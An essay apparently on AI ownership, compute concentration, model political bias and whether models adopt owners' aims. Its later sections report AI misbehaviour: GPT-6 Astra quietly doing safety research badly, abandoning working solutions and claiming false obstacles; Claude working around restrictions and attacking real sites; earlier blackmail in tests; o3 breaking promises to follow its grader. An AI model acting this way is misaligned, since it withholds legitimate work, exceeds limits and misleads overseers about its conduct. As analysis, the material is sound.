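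People might keep their purchasing power for a time, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI only has to disrupt the things people rely on to reach their goals.

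Spreading ownership widely would help with people's loss of income but probably less with their loss of influence. Even if every citizen held shares in AI companies, these shareholders would be tempted to vote for the managers who paid the highest dividends, and those managers would have the same reasons to replace people. An owner with no serious competitors could keep people in charge without falling behind, and so could every owner in a country that required it by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to lobby against such laws.

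The process also takes time, which gives people a chance to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such stories assume that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each part of society would be under pressure from the others, so by the time people agreed on what was happening, they might have much less power to change it.

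## The view that advanced AI favours one kind of owner

Arguments about who ought to own advanced AI matter less if only a few kinds of organisation could own it. Frontier AI might be inherently political in Langdon Winner's sense, meaning that it requires or favours a particular arrangement of power, for two reasons. Training it takes more money, chips and electricity than most organisations can get, and developers have a reason to restrict access to a model that could do great harm if misused.

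Neither feature determines who the owner must be. A technology that only the rich can afford might belong to a company, a state or a very large pension fund, and one that needs guarding might belong to anyone who can pay for security.

### The price of being first

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs behind its released models. Most of the rest went on experiments to find out what works.

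Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI costs and who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

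Even a developer with enough money can struggle to get chips. Chips were so scarce in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Marciniak describes how such an advantage reinforces itself, as computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation.

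The effect reaches beyond the industry through its demand for electricity. Marciniak notes that in parts of London, data centres compete for grid capacity, and a shortage of it has delayed new housing. A few buyers of electricity can be large enough to influence what a grid operator builds, while remaining free to take their data centres to another country.

All this makes a good case that training a frontier model requires a very large organisation, or at least a very large budget, but a weaker case that it requires any particular kind of owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a developer needs access to a data centre but doesn't have to own one. It does need outside money. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), planned infrastructure costs far more than the developers' current profits, though finance is unlikely to be the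 first constraint. The need for outside money favours organisations that can sell shares or collect taxes over charities and universities. But investors do not have to get votes in return, as Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic show.

State backing does not remove the shortage of chips either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is a poor measure of a whole country, but the comparison suggests that access to the best chips can matter more than whether the owner is public or private.

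### Guarding a dangerous model

The argument from danger resembles the one about plutonium, where the fear of theft makes searches and surveillance seem like common sense. Grey and Segerie warn that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. If a model can do that, a stolen copy of its weights would be dangerous, so its developer has good reasons to limit who can access the weights, check the backgrounds of those who can and monitor what they do. A government worried about theft has good reasons to require these measures.

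In some ways, a model's weights are harder to guard than plutonium. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so nobody may notice. Even if the theft is discovered, the authorities could search every computer in the country and still not know whether a copy remained abroad. Some of the most valuable secrets are also in people's heads. Most research spending goes on finding out what works, so a rival who learned the answers could avoid much of the expense. A careful developer would therefore want to vet even researchers who never touch the weights.

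On the other hand, plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, whereas any one model may need guarding for only months. Once someone has released an equally capable open-weight model, a thief has little left to gain. The pressure to monitor people for security then moves from the developer's staff to everybody else. For example, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that cannot keep such a model secret might instead want to monitor the people who run it, the companies that rent out chips or the laboratories that sell DNA.

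AI also differs from the bomb in that a developer can sell a model's work without handing over the model. Anthropic, for example, keeps its weights private and has millions of customers. For now, secrecy and vetting are strongly compatible with frontier AI but not required by it, since several developers give their weights away. These measures would come closer to being required if a single stolen copy could cause a catastrophe and no defence was available.

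### AI inside government

Most governments will use models that someone else trained. Keymolen and van der Haak apply Winner to this situation and separate what AI *requires* from what it *attracts*. It attracts the partnerships with private companies mentioned earlier, and they argue that it requires a new, horizontal form of governance. Horizontal governance usually means that departments and outside bodies settle things between themselves instead of taking orders from the top. AI also fixes some environmental and working conditions in advance, because the data centres and the labour behind a system come with it.

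This is nearly the opposite of the atom bomb, which Winner thought needed a single rigid chain of command. When a ministry adopts AI, its authority may spread among more people, some of whom work for a supplier. Keymolen and van der Haak think governments have to recognise this tendency in order to resist it, which implies that they can.

Switching providers gets harder with time. Marciniak points out that a customer who has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one provider faces high costs in moving to another. He sees a similar problem in universities, where free cloud credits give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford but may steer them towards topics that suit the provider. Researchers who depend on a company's computers are also in an awkward position to check its claims. But these problems result partly from earlier purchasing decisions. A ministry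 that kept its data in a portable form and employed a few engineers of its own could switch more easily.

### How far behind everyone else is

Cheaper models from other developers are only slightly worse than the leading ones, which suggests that frontier AI doesn't require a handful of giant owners. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in hacking, of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

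Chinese developers, who make many of these models, have kept up on far smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026). Followers should be able to save money because the leaders have already made the expensive mistakes, although some of the savings may come from copying American models' outputs. If followers can skip experiments, they should devote a larger share of their research computing to final training runs, and Denain and Wu checked whether they do. MiniMax's share was 23%, compared with about 10% for OpenAI, but Z.ai's was only 12%. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence either way.

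Using a model is also getting cheaper. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models now deliver 90% of the flagships' capability at one-sixth of the cost. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets*, found that the cost of answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best models.

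These figures are compatible with the rising costs of frontier developers, because any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheaper while staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Part of that expense comes from competition rather than the technology itself, since being at the frontier means being ahead of other developers. If every developer halved its budget, the frontier would advance more slowly, but some developer would still be in the lead.

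Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the risk. A lag that short gives society little time to prepare for misuse, because almost anyone will soon have access to a dangerous capability. It also limits how much a company can overcharge, since customers can go elsewhere. But even a few months' lead could bring a large military advantage if, as Forethought fears, AI could soon do years of military research in that time.

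The gap doesn't seem to be closing. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

### Bostrom on spreading the technology

If AI tends to concentrate power, an obvious remedy is to give the technology away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing algorithms and source code as soon as possible. He asked how openness would affect two problems: getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, and getting the people empowered by AI to use it for the common good.

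Openness helps with part of the second problem. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers can differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front and a small group is less likely to end up with everything. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI.

The same crowding makes the first problem worse. Suppose a developer has finished a powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if ten rivals are just behind, waiting may only give the lead to whichever of them cares least about safety. A safety method that made the system run a hundred times slower would be just as hard to adopt.

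In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the two effects could offset each other. In the previous section's example, a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.4 gave a 50% risk of disaster. If openness halves the lead and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 75%. But Bostrom also thinks that developers who expect to share the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to rush. If openness also halved their hostility, the risk would return to 50%.

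But he doubts that a promise to share would be believable. A developer could be open now, while it has little to lose by it, and become secretive when the technology becomes dangerous. Secrecy might be the safest course at that point, but a developer that can reverse its policy has not committed itself to sharing later.

Bostrom also does not think that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw. Many independent owners would also be a problem if some future weapon were cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, because only one of them would have to use it.

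Openness helps small groups when ideas are scarce. If everyone works in secret, each group has to discover everything alone, which gives large groups a disproportionate advantage. For example, if a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, a laboratory with 100 researchers competing against ten laboratories with 10 each has a 91% chance. If everyone shares their ideas and the winner is whoever adds the last one, a group's chance might rise only in proportion to its size, which would give the large laboratory a 50% chance. When hardware is scarce, openness instead helps those who already have the computers, whom Bostrom expected to be existing governments, companies and wealthy people.

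Spending in 2026 suggests that hardware is now very scarce. Bostrom, however, described computing power as fairly widely distributed and thought a single corporation was unlikely to get most of it. No company has, but Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Publishing better algorithms today could therefore strengthen a few cloud companies more than it strengthens ordinary people or most governments.

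Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about code and science would probably increase existential risk in the long run, despite its near-term benefits. He favoured openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals. His analysis fits open-weight models imperfectly, because releasing weights gives people a finished model without everything they would need to reproduce it. That probably helps rivals train the next model less than publishing everything would, but it helps someone who wants to misuse the released model more.

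### Training, running and adapting a model

Whether AI favours concentrated control depends on whether the model already exists. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. A household could not afford that many chips, but a hospital group or a city government could rent them. A smaller model will run on a good home computer.

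Running a model for everyone takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its users, who now number around a billion. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. If agents do much of the world's work, whoever has the chips will decide how many agents work for whom. The five largest frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but their share is rising. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

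Adapting a model is the least demanding stage. Anyone with the weights can change how it behaves, including by removing its safeguards. Customers of a closed model can adapt it only as far as its developer allows, but that limit is the developer's choice and has little to do with how the technology works.

Winner distinguishes between what a technology requires and what merely suits it, and between the project and the society around it. These distinctions give roughly the following results.

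| Arrangement | Stage | Strength of the claim | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to an enormous amount of computing power | Training at the frontier | Required with current methods | Internal |
| Investors or taxpayers who can supply billions of dollars | Training at the frontier | Required | External |
| Private rather than public ownership | All | Chosen | Internal |
| Dependence on a few chip and cloud suppliers | Training, and running for millions of users | Strongly compatible | External |
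| Secrecy and vetting of staff | Training, and storing closed weights | Strongly compatible, more so as the danger grows | Internal, with a risk of spreading |
| Private partners in government | Running and adapting | Strongly compatible | Both |
| A developer's veto over changes to the model | Adapting | Chosen | External |

The two requirements apply only to organisations that want to be at the frontier. A country content with year-old models could run and adapt them under almost any kind of ownership, including a cooperative or a public library. It would still depend on somebody richer to train the models and give them away. Moonshot, for example, could decide not to give away its next model, though it cannot take back Kimi K3.

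## Does an AI system take on its owner's aims?

A country that runs somebody else's model may get some of the developer's opinions along with it. Whether it would also get the developer's aims is a separate question. A system's opinions are the answers it gives when asked, while its aims are what it keeps pursuing when its circumstances change. People who fear whoever controls the AI usually assume that it will serve the controller's aims, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can yet choose an advanced system's aims. Researchers know much more about opinions, which are easier to measure.

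### Opinions and where a model comes from

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in up to six languages. They didn't ask for opinions directly, because a model's answers to such questions can change with the wording. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how the writer probably felt about the person.

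American models writing in English portrayed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models portrayed Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

Comparing companies within one country gives better evidence of owners' influence, because the companies share a language and a legal system. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. This fits the two companies' reputations, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, which few people would have guessed from their owners' politics. In China, Baidu's model supported the country's values and policies more than Alibaba's did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu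 was aiming at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one, in which case their intended customers would explain the difference. They did not try to establish causes, because most developers publish too little about how they train their models.

In a later study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in before elections. The models' positions were all close together, left of the average member of parliament, and the country a model came from did not predict its position (p = 0.872). Answers from different companies' leading models agreed more closely than those of politicians from the same party.

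Barmettler also gave leading models the official booklets for 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Most now agreed with the centre more than with the left, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted yes only three times. It rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, a pattern that does not clearly reflect anyone's ideology.

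The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese developer has little reason to care about a Swiss minimum wage but has legal reasons to care about what its model says about dissidents. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the models from China refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability does not explain it.

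Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the difference, and that the model's academic origins might also explain it. Still, regulation seems the most likely explanation, and it would have increased refusals without a change of owner.

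### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok is an obvious place to look for an owner's personal influence, because Elon Musk controls xAI, the company that makes it, and has strong, public political opinions. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's replies had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *State media control influences large language models*. Anyone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start of each conversation, can change millions of answers at once without retraining the model.

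In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements.

Willison thought xAI had probably not told Grok to consult Musk. Grok would repeat its system prompt to anyone who asked, and the prompt did not mention Musk. It instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its own opinion led it to look for Musk's. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok instead compared the arguments on both sides. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended Grok to search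 for Musk's views.

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If that account is right, Musk's opinions reached the answers without anyone deciding that they should, and the company then used its control to keep them out.

Musk's politics might also show up in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a program to estimate how likely the writer of each sentence was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals, then subtracted the second estimate from the first.

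Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. For politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos could relate this to their voting records, which political scientists score from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

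Grokipedia exaggerates differences in both directions and adds some shift to the right. It moves a conservative with a score of 0.5 to the right by 0.18 and a liberal with a score of −0.6 to the left by 0.07, while a moderate Democrat at about −0.3 does not move. A model that describes each politician in the language of their supporters could produce the exaggeration without any instructions from Musk.

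Koch and Posztos also checked for favouritism towards Musk's allies. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference is well within the margin of error. Because the groups are small, the check could have missed a modest bias, though it probably would have detected a large one.

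### Governments that neither own nor regulate the model

A model's training text can also reflect someone's politics, and developers do not write most of it. Waight and colleagues examined this in six studies, five of them about China. They started with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or selected for an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state's articles. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the text had spread widely.

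Companies keep their training data secret, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on the same material by giving models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed phrases typical of the Chinese web no more often.

The third study is the most informative because it changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained copies of it further on different Chinese texts. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. With 64,000 documents, the copies gave these answers, in Chinese, to the question of whether China is an autocracy:

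| Additional training text | Answer, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democracy |

The two kinds of news covered the same topics and dates, so subject matter alone cannot explain the scripted articles' larger effect. But Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment. A commercial model already trained on a lot of it would probably change less.

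The fourth study asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but saw no such difference on questions not about China. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked.

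The last study covered 37 countries that each have most of the world's speakers of one language, such as Turkmenistan and Denmark. It used 4,941 prompts and compared answers in the local language with answers in English. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The Chinese experiment makes state media a plausible cause, though nobody has repeated it for the other countries.

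Waight and colleagues ran their original audits in 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on his website that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

Claude is more complimentary about Xi Jinping in Chinese, though presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted this. The Chinese government neither owns nor regulates the company, and Waight and colleagues think the government's influence so far has been unintentional. They worry that governments will now try it on purpose. Developers can still change a model after it has been trained on text from the web, because they go on to train it to give the kind of answers they want. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research by Bladon and Bent that traces much of models' geopolitical bias to this later stage. A new owner could therefore change a lot, but would first have to notice what the model had learned.

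### A model that did less than its developer wanted

OpenAI has an interest in models that help with its safety research. In August 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra was doing some of this work badly. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report.

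OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. These figures come from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

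Excluding open refusals narrowed the six-point gap only to five points. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

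Readers of the report disagreed about how bad this was. An OpenAI employee known as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Soares took the surprise as a sign that OpenAI does not know what is going on inside its models.

The caution probably came from OpenAI's own training. According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI could also remove the gap by subtracting the changes that one training dataset had made to the weights, but could not establish the exact cause. The company had therefore changed its model's behaviour in a way that nobody had asked for and that its monitors mostly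 missed.

### Actions outside the limits

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

An earlier group of incidents seems more serious but is weaker evidence about aims. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models attacked real organisations, and one of them, Opus 4.7, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic reported that the models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring that accompanies a released product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration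 mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were doing roughly what they had been told to do, but to real targets. Accurate information might have prevented that, but it would not stop a model that works around restrictions it has already recognised.

Developers can respond to such behaviour once they see it. Anthropic reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing tests had missed and that it found while using a long-running model internally. The company paused access to the model while it built new tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI later cancelled the release of that model, which was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and explaining what it had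 done.

An owner who cares about these failures is better than one who releases the model anyway. But if a company withholds a model because of them, its training did not produce what the company wanted.

### Whose approval a model seeks

A model that passes every test may be pursuing what its developer wants or a high score from the grader, the automated process that rates its work. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

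Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

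| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, whichever option the company's leaders favored. In some cases it mentioned the conflict in its written reasoning. The tendency to follow the grader also grew during training for trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program.

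If a model like this changed hands, replacing the leadership and announcing better values would have little effect on the model. Changing the grader would matter more. The developer builds the grader, so it still has a lot of influence, but a grader can reward only what it can detect. Højmark and colleagues add that when no grader is present, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to its developer's intentions. Their test also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

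The finding may not fully apply to commercial products, because the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that companies normally add and the experiments covered programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would remove the problem, because a model that is good at getting high scores from graders will also get them from graders that check for safety.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of a smaller model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, each copy consistently followed the one it had been trained to please. So in a narrow setting, developers can get a particular loyalty by training for it directly.

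### Shaping answers and fixing aims

xAI tried to change how Grok arrived at its opinions by adding a sentence to its instructions. Fixing an aim would take much more. The developer would have to make sure that the system kept pursuing it in situations nobody had tested, including ones where it could get away with doing something else. The studies of political opinions don't test this. DeepSeek's refusals may satisfy Chinese regulators, but they reveal very little about what the model would do if it were running a ministry.

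For some purposes, an owner only needs to shape a model's answers. A government that wants to keep people from learning about a dissident, for example, needs a model that usually refuses to discuss him or gives false information about him. Owners and regulators can already make models do this, so the danger of a few people using AI to influence what everyone else believes doesn't depend on solving alignment.

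A coup would demand more of the system, which would have to stay loyal in a crisis unlike anything in its training. A secret loyalty would also have to survive any later training. Astra's behaviour gives a plotter another reason to doubt that his systems would stay loyal, but the same unreliability in a legitimate government's systems could ruin its attempt to stop him.

The formula in the first section used one number, *a*, for the chance that a system does what its controller wants. For present models, *a* seems to depend heavily on the task. It is fairly high for tone, opinions and routine work, and lower for long tasks in which a shortcut helps or the instructions conflict with something the model learned earlier. The formula's result for a catastrophe depends on the value of *a* in the situations that researchers have the least evidence about.

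More capable systems may or may not take on their owners' aims. The late version of o3 followed its grader more than the early one, and Astra had a problem that its predecessor did not. But developers have reduced some kinds of misbehaviour after discovering them. A superhuman system would probably understand its owner's wishes very well, but o3's reasoning shows that a model can recognise what its developer wants and still do something else.

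### Results that would move each side

The view that owners pass on their aims to AI systems would be less plausible if several developers seriously tried to prevent departures like Astra's and these still became more common with each generation. Failure by one careless company would be much weaker evidence. Evidence that models regularly stopped behaving well when they had good reason to believe nobody was grading them, despite having behaved well in tests, would also weaken the view.

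A blind experiment would be the most useful test of the view that nobody can choose an advanced system's aims. A developer could train copies of a very capable model to pursue different aims, and outside testers could try to match each copy to its aims by observing its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If they succeeded, and the aims survived a lot of further training, it would be harder to maintain that *a* is near zero for everyone. Repeating the result over several generations would strengthen the evidence.

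Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that even this would involve only systems too weak to take over. That is a fair objection to any test of behaviour, so evidence from inside the models might persuade them more. A little already exists. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic in which researchers could tell from Claude Fable 5's internal activity whether a training task was easy to cheat on. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour. Researchers would still have to use such evidence to identify a system's aims before it acted, and then show that their predictions were correct.

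## Do some kinds of owner handle dangerous technology more safely?

Even an owner who cannot choose an AI system's aims decides how long to test it, when to release it and what to say after an accident. Some kinds of owner may make these decisions better than others. There are few AI companies, and they differ in many ways besides ownership, so comparing them is a poor way to find out. Other industries come closer to an experiment, because some plants and buildings changed owners while the technology inside them stayed the same.

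### Nuclear plants sold to new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change over the same years at the plants that were not. If reactors were getting safer everywhere, the improvement would appear in both groups and cancel out.

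Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure fell at the sold plants relative to the others. In a shorter article, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. She also cites Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's finding that the sales raised the plants' output by 10 percentage points. A plant that went from 80% to 90% of its capacity with the same number of accidents would have 11% fewer accidents per unit of electricity.

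The improvement itself is in dispute. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The critics' prediction still looks wrong, but the evidence that the new owners were safer is fairly weak.

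Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant costs a lot to build and little to run, so every day of operation is very profitable. An accident that leads to a long shutdown therefore costs the owner far more than the repairs. Utilities had less to lose from a shutdown because their regulated prices covered their costs. She thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and might not hold for a plant that is about to close permanently. The result also provides little direct evidence about the risk of a meltdown, since there have been too few to measure that risk and the owner would not pay for most of the damage.

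A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked at deregulation in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power. It found no widespread safety lapses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the long-term safety records of the airlines and railways improved. But the researchers saw very rapid change as a risk.

### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Stronger profit incentives had a much worse effect in nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to make a large return within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 American for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, using records for 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these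 homes.

The researchers first compared each home before and after its sale, allowing for changes in its local market. The share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had begun taking healthier patients after the sale, which would hide some of the harm.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home, so some patients end up in a private equity home mainly because it is the closest. Living near one was unrelated to how ill patients appeared to be. On this comparison, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%. If 0.3 points is about 2% of the average death rate, that average is around 15%, and an 11% increase means between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients.

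The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3% per patient. They also employed more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, which may be why the extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. The effect was the same when the researchers looked only at very large chains that had not grown, so it does not seem to come from small homes joining big companies. We cannot tell from the study what would happen if private equity bought homes at random, because the buyers chose larger, urban homes with better-paying patients.

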